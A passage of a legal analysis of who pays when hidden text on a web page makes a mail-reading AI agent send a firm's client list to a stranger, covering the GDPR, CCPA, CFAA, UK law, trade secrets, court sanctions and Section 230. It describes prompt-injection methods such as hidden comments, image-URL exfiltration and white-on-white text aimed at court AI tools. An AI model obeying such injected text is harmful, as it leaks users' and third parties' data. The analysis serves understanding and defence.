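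The ICO's report carries less weight than the paper from the Spanish authority, the AEPD. *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, notes that the ICO did not intend the report as guidance or as "formal regulatory expectations". The AEPD issued its paper as guidance, but courts don't have to follow it. According to Inside Privacy, the Dutch authority also warned in February 2026 that organisations using highly autonomous agents remain fully accountable for the risks.

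An organisation might instead be tempted to blame the employee who used or supervised the agent, but the AEPD would limit this. It says the employee should have a clearly assigned responsibility, but that this can't replace the organisation's own care in designing the work and choosing the agent. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *juris* (2024). A German legal database company had kept sending a lawyer advertising after he objected, and it blamed staff who had not followed its instructions. The Court held that a company can't escape liability merely by pointing to a mistake by someone acting under its authority. It would be odd if a company could escape liability more easily because software made the mistake.

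### Controllers, processors and joint controllers

Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, a controller decides, among other things, whose data to use, how long to keep it and who may receive it. A processor can make more technical choices, such as which software to run.

The AEPD suggests working out the roles by asking what they would be if people did the same work without an agent. If Ana had hired an office services company to handle her mail, her firm would be the controller and the company the processor. The AEPD therefore treats a company that supplies a complete agent as a processor when it handles personal data for its customer's purposes. An outside service that receives personal data to help with the task, such as the AI vendor's model, is also a processor. A website that only provides non-personal information,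 and can't link the request to a particular user, has no role.

| Party | Likely role for the client list | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's firm | Controller | Very little, since it collected the data for its own business |
| App maker | Processor | Using the data for its own purposes, such as improving its product |
| AI vendor | Processor working for the app maker | Training on the data, which would make it a controller, or never receiving the data, which would leave it with no role |
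| Supplier that hosts the page | None | Receiving personal data from the agent |

An agent complicates these roles because it makes some of the controller's choices. Ana's lawyer could argue that the app maker is a controller because it designed a product that decides which data to use and who receives it. The app maker would answer that it has no interest of its own in Ana's clients and that the agent works only on tasks she sets. The app maker has the better argument under the AEPD's approach, but the ICO lists the division of roles along the supply chain among the new risks from agents.

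Two companies can also be joint controllers. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court of Justice held that the shop and Facebook were joint controllers for collecting and transmitting the data, which benefited both, but that the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. If the app maker and the AI vendor agreed to train a model on customers' mail, they could be joint controllers for the training. That would not make them joint controllers for the agent's ordinary work, during which Ana's leak happened.

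An AI vendor can fall outside the GDPR. If the app maker downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the vendor never handles the client list, so it is neither a controller nor a processor. The GDPR's recitals only encourage the makers of such products to take data protection into account. To claim against the vendor, the clients would have to rely on product liability or negligence, however badly the model resists injected instructions.

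### The duty of appropriate security

Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to have security appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the work, and how likely and serious the harm to people could be. Ana's firm and the app maker therefore each have their own duty, and either can breach it separately.

The AEPD suggests a minimum standard for agents, the "Rule of 2", which others have adapted from browser security. The rule is that an agent must never do all three of the following without safeguards: process unchecked outside content, access sensitive information, and act automatically. These conditions are close to Willison's "lethal trifecta", except that automatic action includes more than sending data out. The AEPD says organisations should not, for example, allow an agent to answer incoming mail by itself if it has unrestricted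 access to sensitive information.

Ana's app broke the rule by doing all of this without asking her. To comply, the app maker could have made the app ask for her approval before acting, accept only content whose integrity it could guarantee, or work without access to personal data. Restricting the content would defeat the purpose of an app that reads mail and web pages, so the realistic options would be asking for approval or narrowing access.

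The AEPD also recommends a list of approved services, checks on what an agent passes to each tool, and human approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications. It describes hidden instructions in emails and web pages, and a technique in which the agent sends data out inside the address of an image. After February 2026, an organisation in Spain would struggle to convince a court that it could not have known about these attacks.

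The AEPD recommends controls that ensure "strict separation between data and instructions", which no current language model can guarantee. Taken literally, this is too demanding, because a court that insisted on it would find almost every agent in breach. Article 32 requires security to be appropriate, not perfect, so it makes more sense to require organisations to compensate for the model's weakness by limiting what the agent can reach and do.

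Regulators can enforce the duty against processors as well as controllers. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million. The company handled data for Britain's National Health Service, and attackers had entered its systems through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication. So an app maker can't assume that only its customers face penalties. But fines go to the state, so affected people still have to bring their own claims.

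### The Bulgarian tax agency case

The leading ruling on compensation after an attack is C-340/21, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023. Hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency in 2019, and the personal data of more than six million people appeared online. Hundreds of them sued, including the claimant in this case, who asked for about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The Court accepted that such fear can count as damage.

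The Court sided with the agency on one important point, holding that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. It reasoned that the GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not eliminate it. National judges must examine the actual measures and decide whether they suited the risk.

The Court then held that the agency, as controller, had to prove that its security was appropriate. An expert's report would not always be necessary or sufficient to do so. Placing the burden of proof on the controller is a major advantage for claimants compared with an ordinary negligence claim, where Ana's clients would have to prove carelessness without access to the firm's records.

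The hackers' crime did not automatically excuse the agency either. To avoid liability, a controller has to prove that it is in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. However, the Court held that when criminals cause a breach, the controller is responsible only if it made the breach possible by failing in its own duties under the GDPR. The controller can also avoid liability by proving that its failure did not cause the damage.

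Ana's firm would therefore have to explain why it connected the mailbox, what it knew about the app's defences, and why it let the app send messages without approval. It might succeed if it had checked the app's security record, kept the client list out of the app's reach where possible and turned on every safeguard, but probably not if it had accepted the default settings without looking at them.

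It is less clear whether the app maker, as a processor, has the same burden. The Court relied partly on the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply but does not mention processors. To escape liability, a processor still has to prove that it was in no way responsible, but the clients might first have to show that it breached a duty.

In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), the Court took a similar approach to a mistake by employees. Staff at a German electronics shop gave one customer's purchase and credit documents to another customer, who had jumped the queue. The Court held that this did not by itself prove that the shop's security was inadequate. The same would apply if an agent gave data to the wrong person, although the organisation would have to explain what it had done to prevent such errors.

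The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how a controller might avoid liability. If criminals had used it, a business customer with sensible settings could have argued that it didn't know about the flaw and couldn't have fixed it. Microsoft, the processor, would have had a weaker defence because it knew about the flaw for five months and controlled the servers.

UK courts can take into account Court of Justice rulings made after 2020, but they don't have to follow them. Data protection claims are especially important in England because of *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a case about hackers who stole customers' data from the company behind Currys PC World. The High Court rejected claims for breach of confidence and misuse of private information because the company had not itself disclosed the data. It also rejected the negligence claim because data protection law already governed the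 company's duties. Ana's clients could try to distinguish the ruling on confidence and private information, since the firm's own software sent the list, but they would still have more to gain from the data protection claim.

### Who has to compensate the clients

Article 82 of the GDPR allows a person to claim compensation for financial or other damage caused by a breach of the Regulation. The claimant has to prove the damage and that the breach caused it. In the EU, people can usually sue in the country where they live, which helps clients whose data leaked through a foreign company's product.

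A controller is liable for damage caused by unlawful processing it was involved in. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. The clients could use both grounds against the app maker, arguing that its security was inadequate under Article 32 and that Ana had told the app to summarise a page, not to give away the clients' details. The app maker would reply that Ana had given the app general permission to send messages.

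The clients would find it harder to claim against the AI vendor. The app maker instructed it to process text and return an output, and it did. The clients' best argument would be that a vendor processing private data for agents must train its model to resist injected instructions as part of its own security duty. The vendor would say that Article 32 covers protecting its servers, not the quality of the model's answers. No court is known to have decided this.

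Parties responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, with a right to contribution. Suppose the clients win 30,000 and collect it all from Ana's firm. If a court finds the firm 10% responsible and the app maker 90%, the firm can recover 27,000 from the app maker. The clients don't have to wait for that dispute to end before they are paid.

Ana's firm also has a separate claim under Article 28, which makes a processor that hires another processor fully liable to the controller if the other one fails in its data protection duties. The app maker therefore can't answer the firm's claim by blaming the AI vendor. It may still try to rely on the liability cap in its contract with the firm, and it is uncertain whether "fully liable" overrides such a cap.

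The firm could also argue that it is not responsible at all. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app, the Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a controller for its processor's data processing, unless the controller could not reasonably be considered to have agreed to that processing. Ana never agreed to send her client list to a stranger. But the case concerned fines, not compensation, and her broad permission to send messages would count against her.

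Ana is unlikely to recover the firm's own loss of 100,000 this way. Article 82 refers to "any person", so a company could try to claim, but the GDPR protects people whose data an organisation handles, and its recitals describe compensation as being for those people. Lost business falls outside that purpose. Data protection law would therefore help Ana mainly with what she has to pay her clients, and she would still need a claim in contract or negligence for the firm's own loss.

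### Reporting the leak

The disclosure of the client list is a personal data breach under the GDPR, even though nobody broke into a server. Article 33 requires the controller to report a breach to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

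The 72 hours may start long after the leak, because under the EDPB's guidelines a controller becomes aware when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Ana received a normal summary, so she had no reason to look for an unexpected message. The app maker might find out first, for example by noticing the same message in hundreds of accounts. If it kept quiet for a month and a client lost money to a fraudulent call in that time, the client could claim that an earlier warning would have prevented the loss. Article 33 does not require a controller to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, and as far as anyone knows, nobody exploited EchoLeak.

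The EU may relax these rules. Its proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws, would extend the reporting deadline to 96 hours and focus reporting on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed both changes because they would cut paperwork without weakening protection, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. If the proposal passes, Ana might not have to report a leak of names and contact details, which might make it harder for her clients to learn of it.

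The change is still some way off. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want national portals for incident reports instead of the single EU portal that the European Commission proposed. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says the Parliament will probably not settle its own position until February 2027. The existing duties apply until the law changes. The Commission did not propose changes to Article 32 or Article 82, so the clients' right to compensation does not depend on the outcome.

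### Whether a deployer should pay for a model it can't repair

Ana's firm could object that it couldn't inspect or repair the model. It bought a finished app and can't retrain the model or see how the vendor trained it. The vendor's terms may forbid reverse-engineering.

The AEPD nevertheless expects controllers to do a lot of checking. Depending on the possible harm to people, they should collect evidence beyond the paperwork, for example by running tests and studying incidents that other organisations have reported. They should also review the supplier's terms whenever they change, which the AEPD admits can happen without notice. Unlike a bank, a firm of five can't employ people to do this. The ICO also doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively.

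But the firm chose the tool and its permissions. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers don't fully control how an agent behaves, but says they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. A firm that can't judge an agent's defences can give the agent less access. The EDPB's guidelines also say that a small customer's inability to negotiate with a large supplier doesn't excuse accepting unlawful data processing terms.

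This reply is convincing when a safer option was available. If the app let Ana turn on approval before sending and she left it off, she should bear part of the clients' losses. The reply is much weaker if the app demanded access to the whole mailbox or offered no approval setting. Every deployer could have refused to use an agent, so if using one were enough to make Ana responsible, any successful attack would lead to liability. The Court of Justice rejected that result in the Bulgarian case.

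The objection is weaker for the app maker. The app maker can't retrain the vendor's model either, but it decides which data the agent can reach, which tools it can use and when it must ask for permission. It can also test the product once for all its customers. A security test costing 50,000 would be too expensive for Ana's firm, but an app maker with 20,000 customers would pay only 2.50 per customer. The ICO similarly expects suppliers of agents for the public to have good controls before they sell them, and to make sure that the agents suit their customers and tasks. The case for making the app maker bear the larger share is therefore strong, even though the clients may sue Ana's firm first.

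### Private users and the household exemption

The GDPR exempts people who handle personal data for purely personal or household purposes. Suppose a man uses an agent to sort his private mail, and hidden text in a message makes the agent send a neighbour's medical letter to a stranger. If the exemption applies, the neighbour can't use the GDPR against him. Ana can't rely on the exemption because she was working, and neither can an employee who connects a personal agent to a work mailbox.

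A court would probably still treat the man's activity as domestic, though the neighbour could argue that the exemption ended when the letter left the household. The Court of Justice refused to apply a similar exemption in *Lindqvist* (2003), where a church volunteer in Sweden had published information about her colleagues on the internet, and in *Ryneš* (2014), where a home security camera also filmed a public street. But Lindqvist chose to publish the information and Ryneš chose where to point the camera, while this man only wanted his own mail sorted.

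His exemption does not protect the companies behind the agent. Under recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household activities. The exemption does not automatically make the AI vendor or app maker a controller. The company may remain a processor acting for an exempt user, but it would still have its own duty to provide appropriate security, and the neighbour could claim for a breach of that duty.

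The company may instead be the controller, because it makes the important decisions about the data. A private user rarely has any say in how long the company keeps the data or which other companies receive it, and the company may use the data for its own purposes, such as training. OpenAI and Anthropic describe themselves as controllers in the privacy policies for their European consumer services. Treating the company as the controller would help the neighbour, because a controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. The companies could still argue that they are controllers only for running the service, and that the user alone decides what happens to the letters in his mailbox.

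There are good reasons to hold the supplier to the higher standard. The ICO thinks members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to govern an agent without help. It expects most people to get personal assistants from outside providers, and notes that such an assistant may need access to messages, calendars and accounts, including information about other people. The AEPD's guidance does not cover this situation because it excludes domestic use.

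Data protection law leaves the largest gap for agents that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and similar systems because of the risk of data breaches and account takeovers. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* reports that users give OpenClaw full access to their computer, including email and files. The private user is exempt from the GDPR, and developers who never receive the data are neither controllers nor processors. The neighbour might have a claim against an AI vendor whose hosted model processed the letter, but if the model also ran on the user's computer, the neighbour could bring a GDPR claim only against the stranger. The EU's product liability rules would not help the neighbour if volunteers supplied the software outside a commercial activity.

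### California's duty of reasonable security

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 82, but California gives people a narrower claim. Under section 1798.150 of its Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act, consumers can sue a business if its failure to maintain reasonable security exposes certain personal information. They can claim their actual losses or an amount set by the statute. The security must suit the nature of the information, a test similar to the one in Article 32.

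In California the burden of proof is on the claimant, who has to show that the security was unreasonable and that this caused the leak, whereas the controller in the Bulgarian case had to justify its own measures. In 2016 the state's Attorney General described a published list of 20 security controls as the minimum for reasonable security. The list predates today's agents, but it included limits on who can access data and on administrative privileges. A claimant could argue that a business should apply the same limits to an agent that can act on instructions in third-party content.

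Ana's clients would probably fail at an earlier stage, because names and ordinary contact details are not enough for this claim. It covers only some kinds of information, such as a name combined with a social security number or medical information, or an email address with a password that opens the account. The people affected by the Comet attack, in which the agent could take passwords, would have a better chance. The law also applies mainly to businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million or trade in personal data on a large scale, so it would not cover a small firm like Ana's.

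The app maker might be large enough, but it would argue that it only handled the data for its customers and was not the "business" responsible for it. In 2021, a federal court in South Carolina rejected a version of this defence at an early stage of litigation over a breach at Blackbaud, which supplies software to charities. The court held that the claimants had plausibly alleged that Blackbaud was itself a business under the Act.

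A defendant might also argue that there was no unauthorised access, because the user had given the agent access to the mailbox. In *Shah v. Capital One* (2025), a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed although no hacker had broken in. The claimants alleged that tracking software on the bank's website had disclosed their information to other companies without permission. That reasoning would help someone whose agent had proper access but sent the data to the wrong person.

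Section 1798.81.5 imposes a broader duty. It has no revenue threshold and covers businesses that maintain personal information they don't own, which could include the app maker. Customers injured by a breach of that duty can sue for damages under section 1798.84. But the duty covers much the same sensitive kinds of information, so it would not help people if only their names and contact details leaked.

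## The case for making the author of the hidden text pay

The moral case for making the stranger pay first is strong because only he wanted Ana's client list to leak. He wrote the comment so that an agent would send him private data. The app maker and the AI vendor may have been careless with the list, but they and Ana are his victims or, at worst, people who failed to stop him.

The law also treats deliberate wrongs more harshly than carelessness. The stranger has no contract with Ana, so no liability cap protects him. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), the House of Lords held that a victim's carelessness doesn't reduce damages for deceit, and an English court would probably treat data theft the same way. In the US, a jury can often add punitive damages, and bankruptcy usually doesn't cancel an individual's debt for a wilful and malicious injury.

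### Four kinds of author

Ana's stranger is a criminal who wants the data. Other authors have different aims, and the case against them is weaker.

A business may plant text to steer agents in its favour. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, the seller's text also raised approval of its product by 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the other two test environments. The agent used what it knew about each user to argue for the product. A misled customer might complain under consumer protection law, but no data leaked. If the text had also told the agent to send the seller the customer's budget and phone number, the seller's position would be much closer to the stranger's, because the seller would have intended to obtain private data.

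Job applicants use similar tricks. In *Prompt Injection Hacking*, Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 résumés, about 1% of which had hidden injections. More than 90% of the injections added false skills or credentials instead of giving instructions, so they could mislead an employer's software without extracting anything from it.

A site owner may plant text telling agents to leave. This is harmless, but it doesn't have the legal effect of a lock. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that the publisher Ziff Davis had failed to show that its embedded instructions telling bots not to copy its sites were a technological barrier under US copyright law, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

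Text that makes an unwelcome agent hand over its user's data is harder to defend. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court held a couple liable for injuring a trespasser with a shotgun they had rigged to fire at anyone entering a bedroom in their empty farmhouse. Although a data leak is far less serious than a gunshot wound, the principle that owners may keep people out but not set traps for them could apply. Alibaba Cloud would have faced this problem if an agent had obeyed its request for a developer's login name and email address. The request went to software that might answer without telling the developer, which would weaken the defense that websites ask visitors for such details all the time.

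An author can also cause a leak by accident. Suppose a trade association's website asks members to email their client lists for a joint mailing. Ana asks her agent only to summarize the page, but it sends her list. The association wrote for human readers and had little reason to expect this, so Ana would struggle to prove even carelessness. The association still couldn't use the list freely. In the *Spycatcher* case (1988), Lord Goff explained that a duty of confidence can bind a passer-by who picks up an obviously confidential document that has blown out of a window.

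### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. It creates several crimes and lets some victims sue. The most relevant crime, under subsection (a)(2)(C), is obtaining information through unauthorised access.

| Element | Is it met in Ana's case? |
|---|---|
| The defendant acted intentionally | Yes, since he wrote the comment to obtain private data |
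| He accessed a computer | Disputed, since the agent opened the mailbox |
| He had no authorisation, or exceeded it | Disputed, since the agent had permission to open the mailbox |
| He obtained information as a result | Yes, if the list reached him |
| The computer was a "protected computer" | Yes, since this includes any computer connected to the internet |

A seller that only steers an agent obtains no information, and an author who misleads an agent by accident does not intend to access anything, so neither commits this crime.

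The stranger would argue that he never accessed Ana's mailbox, because his comment sat on the supplier's page until her app fetched it. Prosecutors have a good answer in section 2(b) of the same title, which punishes a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had done it himself. The stranger would clearly have committed a crime if he had opened Ana's mailbox and copied the list. It is less certain that Ana could rely on that section, because it concerns criminal punishment and her claim would be civil.

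### *Van Buren* and the agent's permissions

The dispute over authorisation comes from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. His password was valid, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. Justice Barrett wrote for the Supreme Court's majority that he had not broken the CFAA. Under the test she called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, and his motive for using the parts open to him is irrelevant.

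Ana's agent had permission to read the supplier's page, open her mailbox and send messages. Like Van Buren, it misused access it already had. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student essay in the Cornell Policy Review, Khanna concludes that an indirect prompt injection can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access. Khanna wants Congress to extend the definition to cover cases where outside text makes a system do more than its user approved.

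But the defendant would be the stranger, who had no permission to enter any part of Ana's mailbox. Barrett distinguished insiders who enter areas that are off limits to them from outside hackers who have no permission at all. The stranger is an outsider, so the agent's permissions should protect him only if a court treats them as his. On this view, it is still harder for Ana to prove that he accessed her mailbox than that he lacked authorisation.

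According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, Barrett's opinion also left open whether a gate has to be a technological limit, the position the law professor Orin Kerr had urged. The digital rights group EFF thinks most of the opinion supports that requirement. If a technological limit is required, the stranger could argue that Ana's app had no gate between outside text and her mailbox. Criminals who used the EchoLeak attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot would have a weaker argument, because they would have had to get past a filter built to stop injected instructions. Victims with well-protected agents may therefore have the best claims against attackers.

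### Kerr's view of SQL injection as trespass

Kerr's work also contains an argument for holding the stranger liable. In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), he considered SQL injection, the kind of attack used against the clothing company Guess. The website accepts text from anyone, and the attacker needs no password. Kerr still considers the attack "unauthorized and illegal", as Khanna quotes him, because it goes against the software's intended function and breaks the norms about how people may gain access.

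Trespass depends on how someone gets in as well as on whether there was an opening. A letterbox is open to anyone with a letter, but not to a thief who pushes a wire through it to hook the car keys. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Morris* (1991), a case about a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet. He had a right to use some of the computers involved, but the court held that he had exploited flaws in their programs instead of using them for their intended function.

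The supplier's comment section is for remarks to readers, and Ana's agent opened the page to summarise it. The stranger used both the comment section and the agent for other purposes, so Kerr's reasoning suggests that his access was unauthorised even though he didn't crack a password.

The comparison with SQL injection has two weaknesses. An SQL attacker sends his command straight to the victim's computer, while the stranger left his on somebody else's page. An agent's intended function is also less clear than a search box's, because users sometimes want the agent to follow instructions it finds. That uncertainty could protect an author whose text asked for something a user might plausibly approve. It would not help the stranger much, because no ordinary request for a summary includes sending a client list to an unknown address.

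### Sending a damaging command

Subsection (a)(5)(A) of the CFAA does not require unauthorised access. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage to a protected computer without authorisation. A court could easily find that ordinary language fits this list, although Khanna doubts that it does. "Information" is a broad word, and an instruction to an agent is a command in the everyday sense.

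Proving damage is harder. The Act defines it as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and Ana still has her client list, unchanged. The definition doesn't include confidentiality, although the Act's rule on extortion does, which suggests that Congress left it out deliberately. Ana could argue that the comment impaired the integrity of the agent, because the agent no longer did only what she had asked. Her case would be much easier if the comment had also made the agent delete the message it sent.

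Even if she proves a violation, the CFAA would probably compensate only part of her $100,000. To sue over a leak like hers, she would normally need losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and she has two years to start. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offence and assessing the damage, but lost revenue counts only if an interruption of service caused it. If her firm spent $15,000 investigating the leak and lost $85,000 in business to a competitor who obtained the list, she could claim the $15,000 but probably not the $85,000, since her systems never stopped working. The stranger might contest even the $15,000, because Barrett wrote that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files.

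Ana also can't sue the app maker or the AI vendor under the CFAA for building a weak product, because the statute doesn't allow claims for negligent software design.

### Computer crime law in the UK and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits Ana's case better. Under section 1, it is a crime to make a computer perform any function with intent to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, making a computer copy or output data counts as securing access to it. The stranger did that when his comment made the agent send the list. He need not have had Ana in mind, because the intent doesn't have to be directed at any particular computer or data. The crime is complete even if the agent reads the comment and ignores it, provided that he made a computer perform a function with that intent.

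He might say that Ana agreed to let her agent read whatever was on the page. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager flooded his former employer with millions of emails, and a judge dismissed the case because email servers exist to receive email. The High Court disagreed because the owner's implied consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. Similarly, Ana's consent to her agent reading a web page wouldn't cover a comment written to steal from her.

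The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems is narrower. It requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right only when the offender infringes a security measure, and it lets them exempt minor cases. Ana's mailbox had a password, but the app was already logged in, so the stranger could argue that he infringed no security measure. The directive's crime of data interference covers deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing data, but not copying it. Member states may go further, so the result depends on national law. Germany's crime of data espionage, for example, requires the offender to overcome a protection against access.

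Neither law gives Ana a civil claim. In England, her firm could sue the stranger for breach of confidence. That claim failed in *Warren v DSG Retail* because the claimant sued the hacked company instead of the hackers, but Ana's firm would be suing the person who took the information. In the EU and the UK, Ana's clients could also sue him under the GDPR, because a thief who decides what to do with their data becomes a controller of it.

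### Trade secrets and *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*

Trade secret law may suit Ana's firm best, since it can compensate business lost to a competitor. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to protect that secrecy. A client list can qualify. The stranger must have obtained it by improper means, which include misrepresentation and electronic espionage. If he acted wilfully and maliciously, a court can award additional damages of up to twice the original amount.

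Ana wouldn't have to prove hacking. In *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant to record its design. They broke no law, but a federal appeals court held that their method was improper. Bush and Gray think such decisions support treating prompt injection as misappropriation, though they note that no court has settled the point. The stranger's best reply is that Ana had not taken reasonable measures to keep the list secret, because she gave it to an agent that obeyed anyone.

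The lawsuit closest to this claim ended without resolving it. OpenEvidence runs an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions. In its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed in Massachusetts that February, the company accused its rival Pathway Medical of dozens of prompt injection attacks meant to extract the system's hidden instructions. It alleged that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie had registered with a Florida medical professional's identification number. OpenEvidence also sued under the CFAA.

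Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replied that the complaint concerned a single 15-minute chat that had revealed nothing. It argued that trade secret law does not cover a failed attempt, that the CFAA does not apply to a website open to the public, and that the cost of blocking a rival's accounts is not a loss under the CFAA. It also cited the US Copyright Office's finding that hostile prompts do not circumvent a technological barrier, because they are technically indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

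OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, after another rival, Doximity, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in its separate suit against Doximity. In that suit, it gave up its trade secret claim and relied on unauthorised access and business torts, according to Bush and Gray. The two companies have since settled (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). OpenEvidence had already settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, in autumn 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

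Ana's case differs in ways that mostly help her. Mullie typed his prompts directly into OpenEvidence's chatbot rather than going through an innocent user's agent, and he wanted the company's own instructions, not its customers' data. The stranger can't use Pathway's two best arguments, because he did obtain something and Ana's mailbox was never open to the public. But he could still argue that he never entered her system, which Mullie could not argue about OpenEvidence's.

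### Sanctions for hidden text in court filings

Courts have punished people for hiding text aimed at the courts themselves. On 12 May 2026, a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500), a tenth of the value of their case. Bush and Gray report that the lawyers had put white text on a white background in a petition, telling any AI system to contest the petition only superficially. Galileu, the AI tool that helps the court's judges draft decisions, detected and blocked the text. The court held that the lawyers had breached their duty of good faith as soon as they inserted the command, whether or not it worked, and referred them to the bar association.

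In the American case, which was governed by Connecticut's rules of court, the Practice Book, the man suing the New York Bariatric Group lost electronic filing as a sanction for putting tiny white text in two filings. A court worker noticed that the spacing differed from that in his earlier documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*.

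Both rulings support the moral case against the stranger who wrote the hidden text, but they help Ana less legally, because judges have special powers to discipline people who appear before them. Neither court had to decide whether hidden text is unauthorised access or compensate a victim for lost data.

### Finding the author and collecting the money

Ana's strongest claims are against someone she may never identify. The stranger could have posted his comment from a throwaway account and hidden his network address. In the US, she could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the supplier to hand over its records. English courts can order similar disclosure under *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), even from a company that did nothing wrong. But the supplier may have kept only a false name. Whether the supplier is liable for carrying the comment is a separate question of platform immunity.

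If she finds him, he may have no money or live in a country that won't enforce the judgment. Liability insurance rarely helps, because policies usually exclude deliberate wrongs. Suppose the search and the lawsuit would cost her 20,000 and give her a one in twenty chance of recovering the full 100,000. Her claim would be worth 5,000 on average, a quarter of the cost of pursuing it. The police can investigate at no cost to her, but a conviction doesn't guarantee compensation.

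The easiest authors to find are businesses with a public address and money to pay. They are also the most likely to have planted text for a reason other than stealing data, which gives them better defences. The law is mostly on Ana's side against a criminal like the stranger in her case, but she and her clients will probably bear the loss themselves unless another party has to cover his share.

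## Whether hosts and AI vendors are immune for other people's text

The supplier that hosted the comment and the AI vendor whose model followed it are much easier for Ana to find than the stranger who wrote it. Both may argue that the law protects them from liability for what other people write. In the US that defence is strong for the supplier and weak for the vendor. In the EU the supplier's protection lasts only until it knows about the comment.

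Immunity only blocks a claim. Even if the supplier or the vendor had no immunity, Ana would still have to prove that it had broken a duty to her.

### Section 230 and the supplier's page

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US statute from 1996, protects websites from most claims over their visitors' posts. Its main clause is subsection (c)(1), and the other subsections define its terms and list exceptions.

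| Part of Section 230 | Meaning | Ana's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| "Provider or user of an interactive computer service", (c)(1) and (f)(2) | Includes anyone who runs a system that lets several users reach a server | Its website almost certainly qualifies |
| "Treated as the publisher or speaker", (c)(1) | The claim blames the defendant for publishing something, or for failing to screen or remove it | Ana would be complaining that it left the comment up |
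| "Another information content provider", (c)(1) and (f)(3) | Somebody else created the information, and the defendant did not help to create or develop it | The stranger wrote the comment alone |
| Inconsistent state law, (e)(3) | A state-law claim that conflicts with (c)(1) can't proceed | Her negligence claim would fail |
| Exceptions, (e) | Federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and sex trafficking | Probably none applies |

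The exception for intellectual property does not cover a Defend Trade Secrets Act claim over a stolen client list, because Congress provided that the Act does not count as an intellectual property law under other federal statutes. In any case, the supplier never obtained the list.

*Green v. America Online* (2003) is the closest precedent. John Green complained that another member had used an AOL chat room to send him a program that disrupted his computer, and that AOL had failed to prevent it. He argued that a program was not "information", but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and held AOL immune. A comment in plain English is more obviously information than a program is, even if its author wrote it for a machine.

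The supplier would keep its protection even after being told about the comment. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted fake advertisements for offensive T-shirts with Kenneth Zeran's phone number, and he received a stream of abusive calls. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but another federal appeals court held AOL immune, partly because services that faced liability after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about. Section 230 also protects a host that removes objectionable material in good faith, as PolicyRisk's *Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material* (2026) summarises. An American host is therefore usually safe whether it deletes the comment or leaves it up.

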